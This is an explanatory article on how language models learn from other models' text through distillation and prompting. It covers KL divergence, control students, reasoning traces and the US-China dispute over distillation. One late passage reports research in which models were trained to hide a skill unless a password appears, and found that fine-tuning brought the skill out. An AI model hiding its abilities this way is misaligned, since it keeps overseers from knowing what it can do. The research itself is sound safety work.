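# How training data and prompts carry capabilities from one language model to another

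## Two ways a language model can learn from another model's text

A language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its input and on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. Another model's text can therefore influence it in two ways. Developers can train the model on that text, which changes its parameters, or someone can include the text in its input, which leaves them unchanged. In both cases, the model that produces the text is the *teacher* and the model that learns from it is the *student*. *Distillation* means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs. *In-context learning* means a change in behaviour that comes from examples or other text in the input, without training.

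Distillation is the older of the two. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, built on earlier work by Rich Caruana. They named the method and used it to compress large image and speech networks into small ones that cost less to run. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, adapted it to text by training small translation models on sentences that a large one had translated. In-context learning became a separate subject of research with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that GPT-3's accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose from 64.3% with no examples in the input to 71.2% with a batch of answered questions. Since 2022, synthetic data, which is training data that a model wrote, has become common. *Self-Verified Distillation*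 (2026) describes early projects in which models wrote both instructions and answers for further training. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* lists several later datasets that teach small models to follow instructions, hold conversations and reason through mathematics.

### Tokens, weights and prompts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software running the model draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probabilities are spread, with lower temperatures concentrating them on the most likely tokens.

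The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that turn text into scores. Pretraining sets them by running the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusting them to give the actual next token a higher probability. The prompt is the text the model receives before it writes. It often opens with a system prompt, which contains an application developer's standing instructions and comes before anything the user types.

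### Four solved problems

Suppose a teacher writes four problems about pumps filling tanks, each with a full solution. In one, a pump that fills the tank in 3 hours runs together with a pump that fills it in 6. The solution adds the rates, 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 of a tank per hour, and gets 2 hours. A student then has to solve a fifth problem of the same kind.

On the prompt route, someone pastes the four solved problems above the fifth. This changes the student's activations, the intermediate values the network computes for each token, but not its weights. A mechanism called attention feeds the activations from the four solutions into the calculation for every later token, which makes a continuation that adds rates more probable. The effect lasts only while the four problems remain in the conversation. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from such examples or recognises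 one it met in pretraining. Recognition seems the better guess for pump problems, because they are common in school textbooks.

On the training route, a program computes the probability that the student gives to each token in the teacher's solutions, then adjusts the student's weights to raise those probabilities. This further training of an already trained model is called fine-tuning. The new weights remain even if the four problems are deleted, and they affect how the student processes every later input, whether or not it involves pumps.

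Training typically takes thousands of examples, according to Brown and colleagues, so four is very few. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that prompting can beat fine-tuning when the dataset is very small. They suggest this is because a prompt gives the model something to condition on, while fine-tuning shifts its predictions about text in general. For example, a student trained long enough on four pump problems will come to predict that other text is about pumps too. The same paper describes an early form of context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one.

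Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper variant. Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, and LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ untouched and learns an addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, so B and A together contain far fewer numbers than W₀. The constant α scales the addition. For a square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, LoRA at rank 4 adjusts 98,304 numbers, compared with 151 million for full fine-tuning. B starts at zero, so the student is unchanged when training begins. After training, a developer can merge the addition into W₀ and later subtract it to recover the original model.

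Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but falls behind once the data contain more information than the added matrices can store. If a skill fails to transfer through a low-rank LoRA trained on a large dataset, the cause may therefore be the low rank rather than the teacher.

Training uses computation once, up front, while a prompt uses it with every question. Suppose the four solutions come to 1,000 tokens. If they are in the prompt, the student processes them again with each new question, unless the operator saves the intermediate values. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it, according to Thinking Machines Lab, and LoRA needs a little over two thirds of that. Ten passes over the solutions therefore take as much computation as reading 30,000 tokens, or somewhat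 more than 20,000 with LoRA, so training uses less computation overall after 20 or 30 questions. But training requires access to the weights, or to a service that will change them, and full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model. A prompt needs only access to the input, though it takes up space there.

### Three ways to distil

Distillation methods differ in how much of the teacher's output they use and in where the text comes from. Let the context c be the prompt plus everything written so far in the response. Let T(v | c) be the teacher's probability that the next token is v, and S(v | c) the student's. Training reduces each loss below, summed over all positions in the response.

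Hard-label distillation trains on the tokens the teacher chose. If the teacher wrote token y after context c, the loss at that position is

−log S(y | c)

One way is ordinary fine-tuning on text the teacher generated, which requires nothing else from the teacher. For each source sentence, Kim and Rush trained the student on the highest-scoring teacher translation their search could find. That translation carried on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability in one language pair, but the best student still ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality.

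Soft-label distillation trains on the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens:

−Σ T(v | c) log S(v | c), summed over every token v

Thinking Machines Lab points out that if the teacher samples its text at the normal temperature, the hard-label loss averages out to the same quantity as the soft-label loss over many samples. Soft labels give the student the teacher's probabilities at each position, while hard labels reveal them only through repeated samples. Hinton and colleagues showed how much a student can learn from these probabilities. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits using a large network's probabilities, and removed every 3 from the training images. The student still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test correctly, once the researchers had corrected its overall bias against answering "3". It could learn what a 3 looks like only from the small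 probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. Training on soft labels requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and in the standard form the two models must share a vocabulary.

When the teacher writes the text, both methods have a weakness that grows with length. The student practises only on contexts the teacher produced, but later has to continue from its own writing. If it mistakenly writes 3 + 6 = 9 hours in the second line of a pump problem, none of the teacher's solutions shows what to do next. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite a classic result on imitation that a small error rate ε per step can, in the worst case, build up to a total error on the order of εT² over T steps.

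On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the response while the teacher's probabilities on that response correct it. In its commonest form the loss at each position is

Σ S(v | c) log [S(v | c) / T(v | c)], summed over every token v, with c taken from the student's own text

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, put the methods into one framework with two settings: the fraction of text that the student writes and the measure of the gap between the models. On-policy distillation can take less computation than fine-tuning on teacher-written text. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter student on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts, and the student scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The lab estimated that reaching 70% this way would take about 2 million prompts. On-policy distillation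 reached 70% in about 150 steps, with between a ninth and a thirtieth of the computation, depending on whether one counts the computation used to write the teacher's dataset.

### Two directions of KL

The on-policy formula above is one direction of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. KL is not symmetric, so the order of the two sets matters. Forward KL, KL(teacher‖student), is Σ T log(T/S) and weights each discrepancy by the teacher's probability. Reverse KL, KL(student‖teacher), is Σ S log(S/T) and weights it by the student's. Song and Zheng show that the soft-label loss equals forward KL plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so lowering one lowers the other.

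The direction matters when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. Take a teacher that opens its solutions equally often with "Let" and "Since" and very rarely with a stray symbol, and two imperfect students:

| | "Let" | "Since" | Stray symbol | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Student B | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

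Forward KL favours student A, which covers both good openings but produces a lot of junk. Reverse KL favours student B, which misses one good opening but writes clean text. *MiniLLM* (2023) uses reverse KL to stop small students from spreading probability over text the teacher would never write. Agarwal and colleagues found that reverse KL reduces diversity and that which direction works better depends on the task.

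Reverse KL also works poorly when the student gives the right token almost no probability, because that token then adds almost nothing to the loss. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested students on facts that only the teacher had learned. Switching from reverse to forward KL raised one model's recall from 10.95% to 54.10%, with the student writing the text in both cases.

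### Facts, skills, styles and dispositions

"The student learned from the teacher" can mean several things, and the four pump problems could carry all of them.

A *fact* is a particular association that the student cannot work out from anything else it has, such as that a US gallon holds 3.785 litres. One tests for it by asking in words the training text did not use. A *skill* is a procedure that works on new cases, here adding rates, and the test is a fresh problem, preferably one built differently from the examples. Most real tasks need both, so a higher score on them does not show which one the student gained. Tang and Yang separated the two with invented arithmetic. Their facts are random tables that map two digits to a third, so knowing one entry does not help in guessing another. Their skill is working through a branching calculation, (a∘b)∘(c∘d), when the student has practised only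 straight chains, ((a∘b)∘c)∘d. Both calculations use the same facts and the same number of operations, but the branching one also requires the student to hold a result and come back to it.

*Style* or *format* is how an answer looks, such as numbered steps, a confident tone, or the result on its own line. People can easily mistake it for skill, because a student that has learned the layout of good solutions can look competent even when its numbers are wrong. Thinking Machines Lab warns that distillation on teacher-written text can pass on a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. Format alone can also raise a score, for instance when the marking program only accepts answers in a certain place.

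A *disposition* is a tendency to act one way when the student could also act another, such as pointing out that a problem lacks a number instead of guessing one. Testing for a disposition requires giving the student that choice in situations unlike the training text. Dispositions can affect behaviour well beyond what the examples show. Askell and colleagues gave models a prompt of 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant. None showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often steered away from harmful behaviour. People wrote that prompt, but a teacher model could have written it. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait from data whose meaning is unrelated to the trait.

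### Why experiments need a control student

When a student model improves after training on a teacher's text, the gain may come from the training itself rather than from anything the teacher knows. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned it on those solutions without checking whether they were correct. The share of test problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Adjusting the original model's temperature raised this share to at most 43.5%. If a stronger model had written the solutions, most readers would have credited that model with the 13-point gain.

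Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, make a similar case against on-policy distillation. They found that when a small student solved mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter teacher rewarded wrong final answers or penalised right ones in 30.6% of cases, and a 235-billion-parameter teacher did so in 50.6%. The student still improved. They then removed the teacher and applied one fixed penalty to the fifth of tokens that the student had rated least likely, and the student's competition scores rose about as much as with the teacher.

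There is no standard amount to subtract for this effect. *Self-Verified Distillation* reports that training a model on its own unfiltered output can also make it worse. Each experiment therefore needs its own *control student*, trained in the same way on data from a teacher that lacks the trait or skill under study. The control should start from the same weights as the main student and get the same prompts and the same amount of text. Comparing the main student with the untrained student is weaker, because it attributes every effect of training to the teacher.

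Tang and Yang used an unchanged copy of the student as the control teacher. Across four models, students of a teacher that could do branching calculations solved 79.10% of those whose structure was new to them, while the control students solved 0.72%, a gap that came from the teacher. This result is compatible with Ding and Zhang's because their student could already do some competition mathematics before training, whereas Tang and Yang's students started with almost no ability at the task. The equivalent control on the prompt route is a prompt of the same length and layout from a teacher without the trait. For the pump problems, that could be four equally tidy solutions from a model that cannot add rates.

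## What a student gains from training on a teacher's answers

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, developers began to fine-tune small open models on its answers, and some reported near parity with it. The makers of one such student, Vicuna, put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained students of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data, much of it conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. Crowdworkers who did not know which model had written each answer rated about 70% of the students' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's.

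### Style without competence

On tests with fixed answers, however, students trained on broad conversational data from ChatGPT did no better than the original models. This was true of every benchmark the researchers tried, including coding, and more data did not help. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 17% correctly before the training and 10% afterwards, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

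The students had mainly picked up how ChatGPT presents its answers. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original model also wrote a list 13% of the time, and the student with the most training did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for ChatGPT itself on a second try. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, when asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, the best student wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but got the content completely wrong.

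The fall from 17% to 10% may overstate the damage. The benchmark counts exact matches, so a chatty answer can fail even if it contains the right name, and Gudibande and colleagues suspected that the conversational training data clashed with the tests. They also had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 22% and a 13-billion-parameter one from 20% to 27%. The researchers concluded that a student can copy a narrow ability far more easily than a teacher's whole range of abilities. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from new facts and how much from learning to answer briefly.

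A teacher's manner can still be worth copying. The students' outputs also became less toxic as training went on, because they had picked up ChatGPT's tendency to decline to answer.

### Learning from written-out reasoning

The evidence changed in 2025, with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek built one, R1, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then fine-tuned smaller open models on 800,000 samples of R1's output. On the AIME 2024 competition, a 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 79.8% for R1. A student with only 1.5 billion parameters solved 28.9%, three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

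The same 32-billion-parameter base model reached 47.0% when DeepSeek gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher. *DAPO* (2025) describes a better recipe that took this base model to 50% in half as many steps. Training on R1's reasoning traces, the working it writes before an answer, therefore produced a score over 20 points higher than reinforcement learning did. The margin can be much smaller. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a comparison from the French company Mistral, whose 24-billion-parameter student averaged 60.71 across benchmarks after distillation and 58.91 after reinforcement learning alone.

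How many traces a student needs depends on its size and the difficulty of the problems. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared DeepSeek's students with others trained on a small curated set of long solutions. At 32 billion parameters, the student trained on the small set scored 87.0% on MATH, a collection of competition problems easier than AIME's, close to the 91.4% of DeepSeek's student. On AIME it scored 36.7%, while DeepSeek's student scored 83.3%. At 1.5 billion parameters, the student trained on the small set fell far behind even on MATH, with 42.6% against 81.8%. An AIME year has only 30 problems, and in this comparison DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored below its 1.5-billion-parameter one, so only the large gaps mean much.

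The traces don't all have to be right, either. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used R1's unfiltered answers to 920 old AIME problems, and about one in seven of those answers was wrong.

Two reports from autumn 2026 show how narrow the gains can be. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model trained once on traces from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved 72.9% of problems from AIME 2025 and 2026, and a second model, trained repeatedly on its traces, solved 73.7%. After a little more training on instructions, the first model rose to 78.0% and the second fell to 11.0%, a drop far larger than the margin of error of about 15 points. *Think Twice* (2026) reports that a Metis-1.6 model, after fine-tuning on 120 billion tokens of long reasoning traces, scored 59.58% on AIME but only 32.76% on a test of following instructions. More training on general data raised the second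 score to 71.07% and left the first almost unchanged.

These results fit the 2023 finding better than they seem to, because the students were trained and tested on mathematics, the narrow kind of imitation that had worked before. They also started from stronger models, and their training text showed a method as well as an answer. Even so, much of what changes in such a student looks like style. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that the tokens whose ranking changed most during training on long solutions were words such as "wait" and "but". In a reasoning trace, though, "wait" often comes just before the model checks a step, so a habit of writing it may be part of the skill.

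### Separating new facts from new skill

Mathematics scores like these do not separate new facts from new skill. Tang and Yang separate them with an invented arithmetic, in which the facts are random digit tables and the skill is doing branching calculations. A query applies one of 25 tables to two four-digit numbers, position by position, so each answer takes four lookups. The tables never appear in the prompt, so the student has to store them in its weights.

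The researchers used four models from three families, with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. Each first learned 20 of the tables and how to work through straight chains of operations. After this, the 4-billion-parameter student solved every seven-step chain in the test, but it solved fewer than 2% of branching calculations and answered almost no queries about the five tables it had not seen.

Copies of each student then became four teachers:

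| Teacher | Knows the five new tables | Can do branching calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | Yes | No |
| Skilled | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| Control (unchanged copy) | No | No |

The students learned from each teacher by on-policy distillation with reverse KL, on 20,000 prompts. Seven operations can form 429 different trees, and distillation used 64 of them. Students of the skilled teacher scored the already reported 79.10%, against 0.72% for control students, on another 128 trees that appeared neither in distillation nor in the teacher's own training. They scored about the same, 80.96%, on trees that only the teacher had trained on. These students therefore learned from their teacher a general procedure for handling branches.

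Facts transferred much less well. Students of the knowledgeable teacher correctly answered 13.12% of single queries about the new tables, compared with 0.03% for controls. They correctly answered only 0.54% of chains made up entirely of these queries. When students gave 32 sampled answers to each single query, at least one was correct for only 15.74% of queries. The best of the four models, Gemma-2-2B, reached 32.95% on single queries. Students of the teacher with both abilities learned to branch but could not reliably recall the new tables.

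The mistakes differed too. A student of the knowledgeable teacher kept the format of a chain but filled in wrong values, such as 0135 where the answer was 8135. A student taught the new tables with forward KL recalled every value correctly in a branching calculation but worked straight through from left to right, because its teacher had never learned to branch.

The 13% score on facts counts only answers with all four digits right. If the digits fail independently, the students got about 60% of single digits right, compared with 10% for guessing, so some factual knowledge did pass to them. More might have passed with longer training or a higher learning rate, since distillation used a rate about a thirtieth of the one that taught the teachers their tables. The experiment also used only one random seed. The contrast with skill still stands, because both kinds of student had the same training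 budget.

Tang and Yang tried the same comparison on real material. One teacher learned the answers to 809 questions about things that entered public discussion in 2026, and scored 84.55% on them. Its student's score fell from 11.25% to 9.64%. Another teacher learned competition mathematics, and its student's score rose from 17.41% to 23.88%, or 13 more problems out of 201. The knowledge teacher's student also improved in mathematics, to 19.40%, although that teacher was worse at mathematics than the student had been before training. The mathematics teacher's student solved only nine more problems than the knowledge teacher's student, a difference that could be chance, so the evidence for skill transfer comes mainly from the invented arithmetic.

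### Why the direction of KL matters for facts

In two of the models, Tang and Yang separately varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the text and whether the loss was forward or reverse KL. Forward KL restored most of the missing facts. With student-written text, it raised Gemma-2-2B's recall from 32.95% to 94.10%, a larger gain than the one already described for Qwen3-4B. In both models, forward KL gave nearly the same results with teacher-written text as with student-written text, so having the student write the text did not help with facts.

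On-policy training did help with skill. Under both directions of KL, students that trained on their own text gave higher probability to correct solutions of branching problems, and in three of four comparisons they also solved more of them. This fits the usual argument for on-policy training, since errors can build up over the many steps of a branching calculation, while a single query about a table has only one step.

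A worked case shows why forward KL is better at teaching facts. Suppose there are three possible next tokens, the teacher is nearly sure of the first, and the student is nearly sure of the second. Each token has a logit, the score that softmax turns into a probability. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the score. Under forward KL the gradient on a logit is simply

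S − T

where S is the student's probability for that token and T the teacher's. Under reverse KL it is

S × (log(S/T) − D)

where D is the reverse KL itself, a formula that Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, also use. Here D is about 4.54.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Student's probability | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.01 |
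| Gradient under forward KL | −0.979 | +0.979 | 0 |
| Gradient under reverse KL | −0.011 | +0.057 | −0.045 |

Forward KL pushes the student strongly towards the right token. Reverse KL multiplies each token's correction by the student's own probability for that token, so even a large correction becomes small when that probability is 0.001. Reverse KL also raises the third token's score about four times as much as the first's, although the third token is just as wrong as the second. The student's loss at this position is high, but the gradient carries little information about which answer is right.

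The problem shrinks quickly once the student gives the right token some probability. Suppose the student spreads its guesses evenly over ten digits, while the teacher gives 0.98 to the right one and splits the rest evenly. The gradient on the right digit is then −0.55 under reverse KL and −0.88 under forward KL. This may explain a result that seems to conflict with the worked case. In *TIP*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation with reverse KL and trained only on positions where the student was confident and the teacher disagreed. These were fewer than 10% of all tokens, but training on them nearly matched training on every token. A student already fairly good at mathematics probably keeps some probability on the right continuation even where it prefers a wrong one.

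The same calculation suggests that the worked case only partly explains the lost facts. Tang and Yang report that where learning stalled, the student was spreading its probability over digits it could not tell apart, which a vanishing gradient does not explain.

Developers can teach a student both facts and skill. On Qwen3-4B, forward KL taught branching about as well as reverse KL, 76.4% against 76.8%. ToDi, which mixes the two directions separately for each token, did better on both tests, with 64.3% on facts and 86.4% on branching. Mixing does not help by itself, since a fixed measure halfway between the two directions recovered only 9.1% of the facts. Tang and Yang also cite a study in which a model did gain facts on-policy, from a copy of itself that had extra information in its prompt.

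Learning facts and learning a skill also changed the weights differently. In Qwen3-4B, learning facts changed the last layers most, while learning to branch mainly changed the early and middle layers. The two sets of changes had almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.05 (1 would mean the same direction). Large sets of numbers often have a similarity near zero by default, but the measure can detect resemblance, since two students that learned to branch under different directions of KL had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.82.

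### When a stronger teacher teaches worse

The best available model is often not the best teacher for a small student. Li and colleagues fine-tuned students of different sizes on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. In one comparison, one teacher wrote long reasoning traces and another of the same size wrote short solutions. In another comparison, one teacher had 72 billion parameters and the other had 3 billion. The table gives each student's average score on five mathematics benchmarks.

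| Qwen2.5 student | Short solutions | Long traces | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Training on long traces hurt every student with up to 3 billion parameters and helped every larger one. Teacher size mattered less. The larger teacher was clearly worse only for the smallest student and was better for most others.

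One explanation is that a correct solution is useful only if the student can follow it. Suppose one pump fills a tank in 3 hours and another fills it in 6. A strong teacher might go straight from those two numbers to the answer that together they take 2 hours. That answer is correct, but a weak student that learns to write it has not learned to add rates.

*Beyond Imitation* turns this idea into a measurement called prefix recovery. The researchers took 1,000 correct teacher solutions, showed a student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each, and let it finish the solution four times from each point. On average, a 0.6-billion-parameter student reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, a 1.7-billion-parameter one 85.5% and a 4-billion-parameter one 91.9%. Success varied widely between solutions. When the researchers separated the solutions the smallest student could usually finish from those it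 often could not, it completed 94% of the first group and 48% of the second. The gap between the groups was 66 percentage points when the student saw only the first quarter and 23 when it saw three quarters, so the student often had trouble getting through the middle of the argument.

The teacher's probabilities helped more on solutions the student found hard to continue. On those, training with reverse KL, which uses the probabilities, beat training on the teacher's chosen tokens by 15.76 points, compared with 8.79 on the easier solutions. A likely reason is that the probabilities cover several acceptable next steps, one of which the student may be able to learn. The larger student benefited less. On a set of olympiad problems, reverse-KL distillation added 4.30 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter student and nothing for the 4-billion-parameter one.

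Prefix recovery partly measures how good the student already is. The student's success before training and the length of the solution together explained 60% of the variation in recovery. Because the researchers chose the hard group by the smallest student's results, some of the larger students' improvement on it could be regression to the mean. The study gives stronger evidence that students differ in which solutions they can use than that this difference causes strong teachers to fail.

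Small students can learn from long reasoning traces. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 83.9% on MATH after training on 800,000 samples, many of them long traces. In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a student of that size did worse after training on 7,500 long traces than after training on short solutions. The amount of training data probably explains part of the difference. The student's earlier training may explain more, since Li and colleagues found that a small model already specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces.

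They also found that a 3-billion-parameter student did better after training on a mix of long and short solutions than on either kind alone, scoring 45.9 when one solution in five was long. This remedy may not work generally, because *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites later work in which even a little long data sharply degraded small students' performance.

A teacher can also be better for one part of a task and worse for another. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained 0.6-billion-parameter students to summarise and label news articles, using the final answers of either a reasoning model or an ordinary model of the same size. The reasoning model's students wrote better summaries, closing 58% of the gap between the untrained student and the teacher, while the ordinary model's students wrote summaries no better than before training.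 On 22 very short articles, however, the reasoning model's students tended to invent details, so they stayed faithful to the source only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for the ordinary model's students. The sample is too small to confirm this difference, but an average over the whole task would have hidden it.

### The dispute over Chinese and American models

What distillation can transfer has become a diplomatic question. In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people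 familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

Distillation is legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them, and training a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many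 times.

The experiments on reasoning traces give the American view some support. Training on R1's traces raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score from near zero to 72.6%, more than reinforcement learning achieved from the same starting point. R1 is a Chinese model, but an American teacher's traces could presumably produce a similar gain.

DeepSeek's work also suggests that a developer can produce long reasoning without copying it from a teacher, though the company has a stake in the dispute. R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without a teacher's traces, solved 77.9% of the AIME 2024 problems. DeepSeek acknowledges that web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add them on purpose. To test whether reasoning can develop without such exposure, it applied reinforcement learning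 to a 7-billion-parameter model released in August 2024, before the first reasoning model came out. That model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same family and size.

An outside developer with access only to a company's service can usually collect text but not the full probabilities that forward or reverse KL needs. The developer can still fine-tune on the answers, which works best for a particular skill with plenty of examples. Matching a leading model across its whole range would take far more, and more varied, examples, or a strong base model.

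Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now also build products on Chinese open models. These developers start from the weights, which carry over far more of a model than its answers can.

Neither side in the Reuters report estimates how much of the progress came from distillation. Measuring that would require training a leading Chinese model twice from the same base, once with output from American models and once without. On the present evidence, distillation is a plausible cause of fast gains in particular skills, but the experiments don't show that it is the main cause of the narrowing gap.

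## New ability or ability the student already had

Students may have improved so much after training on R1's reasoning traces because the traces taught them methods they lacked, which is *acquisition*, or because the traces led them to use methods they had met in pretraining but rarely applied, which is *elicitation*. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) argues that the difference matters for safety, because people with little data and computing power may be able to elicit an ability that they could not teach.

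One way to distinguish the two is to measure how often the student solves each problem before training. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, treat a problem as within a model's reach if the model's chance of solving it in one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. By this definition, a gain on problems within reach is elicitation, and a gain on problems beyond it is acquisition. They sample 256 answers to each problem. If all are wrong, the model's chance of success is below 1.2%, with 95% confidence.

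This test only detects abilities that show up in the student's answers. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, such a model can fail every time at a task it is able to do. Fine-tuning was the best way to bring out the hidden skills. Because a hidden skill and a missing one can look identical before training, researchers also ask how much the training had to change in the student or supply to it.

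### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers usually draw n answers, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The result depends heavily on k:

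| Chance of success per attempt | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 (blind guess among four options) | 25% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 14.9% | 92.4% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 (blind guess at an AIME answer) | 0.1% | 1.6% | 22.6% | 64.1% |

Pass@k is therefore useless for multiple-choice questions unless k is very small. Even on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a model guessing at random would get nearly a quarter of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and for five of six in AIME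 2024. Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

The number of attempts allowed per problem, k, can also decide whether a gain counts as elicitation or acquisition. Tang and Yang's control students solved 0.72% of branching calculations. If they had the same chance on every problem, they would solve 84% of them at least once in 256 attempts, and everything the skilled teacher added would count as elicitation. At k = 10, the same gain would look like acquisition. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would produce a correct solution.

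A model can also fail at every k because of how its answers are sampled. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that drops the least likely tokens, which together hold about 5% of the probability at each step. A solution that needs one of those tokens never appears, no matter how many answers the model generates.

Pass@k also does not measure how a model solves a problem. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model either by reinforcement learning or on their own correct answers. Both kinds of student solved about 97% of GSM8K problems within 32 attempts, but the reinforcement-learning students' correct solutions were 15% less varied in wording. On harder problems, these students did better than the others at one attempt but no better than the original model. Comparing the students only with each other would have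 made a smaller loss look like a gain.

### The argument from small changes

Much of the case for elicitation rests on how little a model has to change. The argument runs:

1. A very small change to the student produces most of the gain.
2. A change that small cannot hold the skill.
3. So the student already had the skill.

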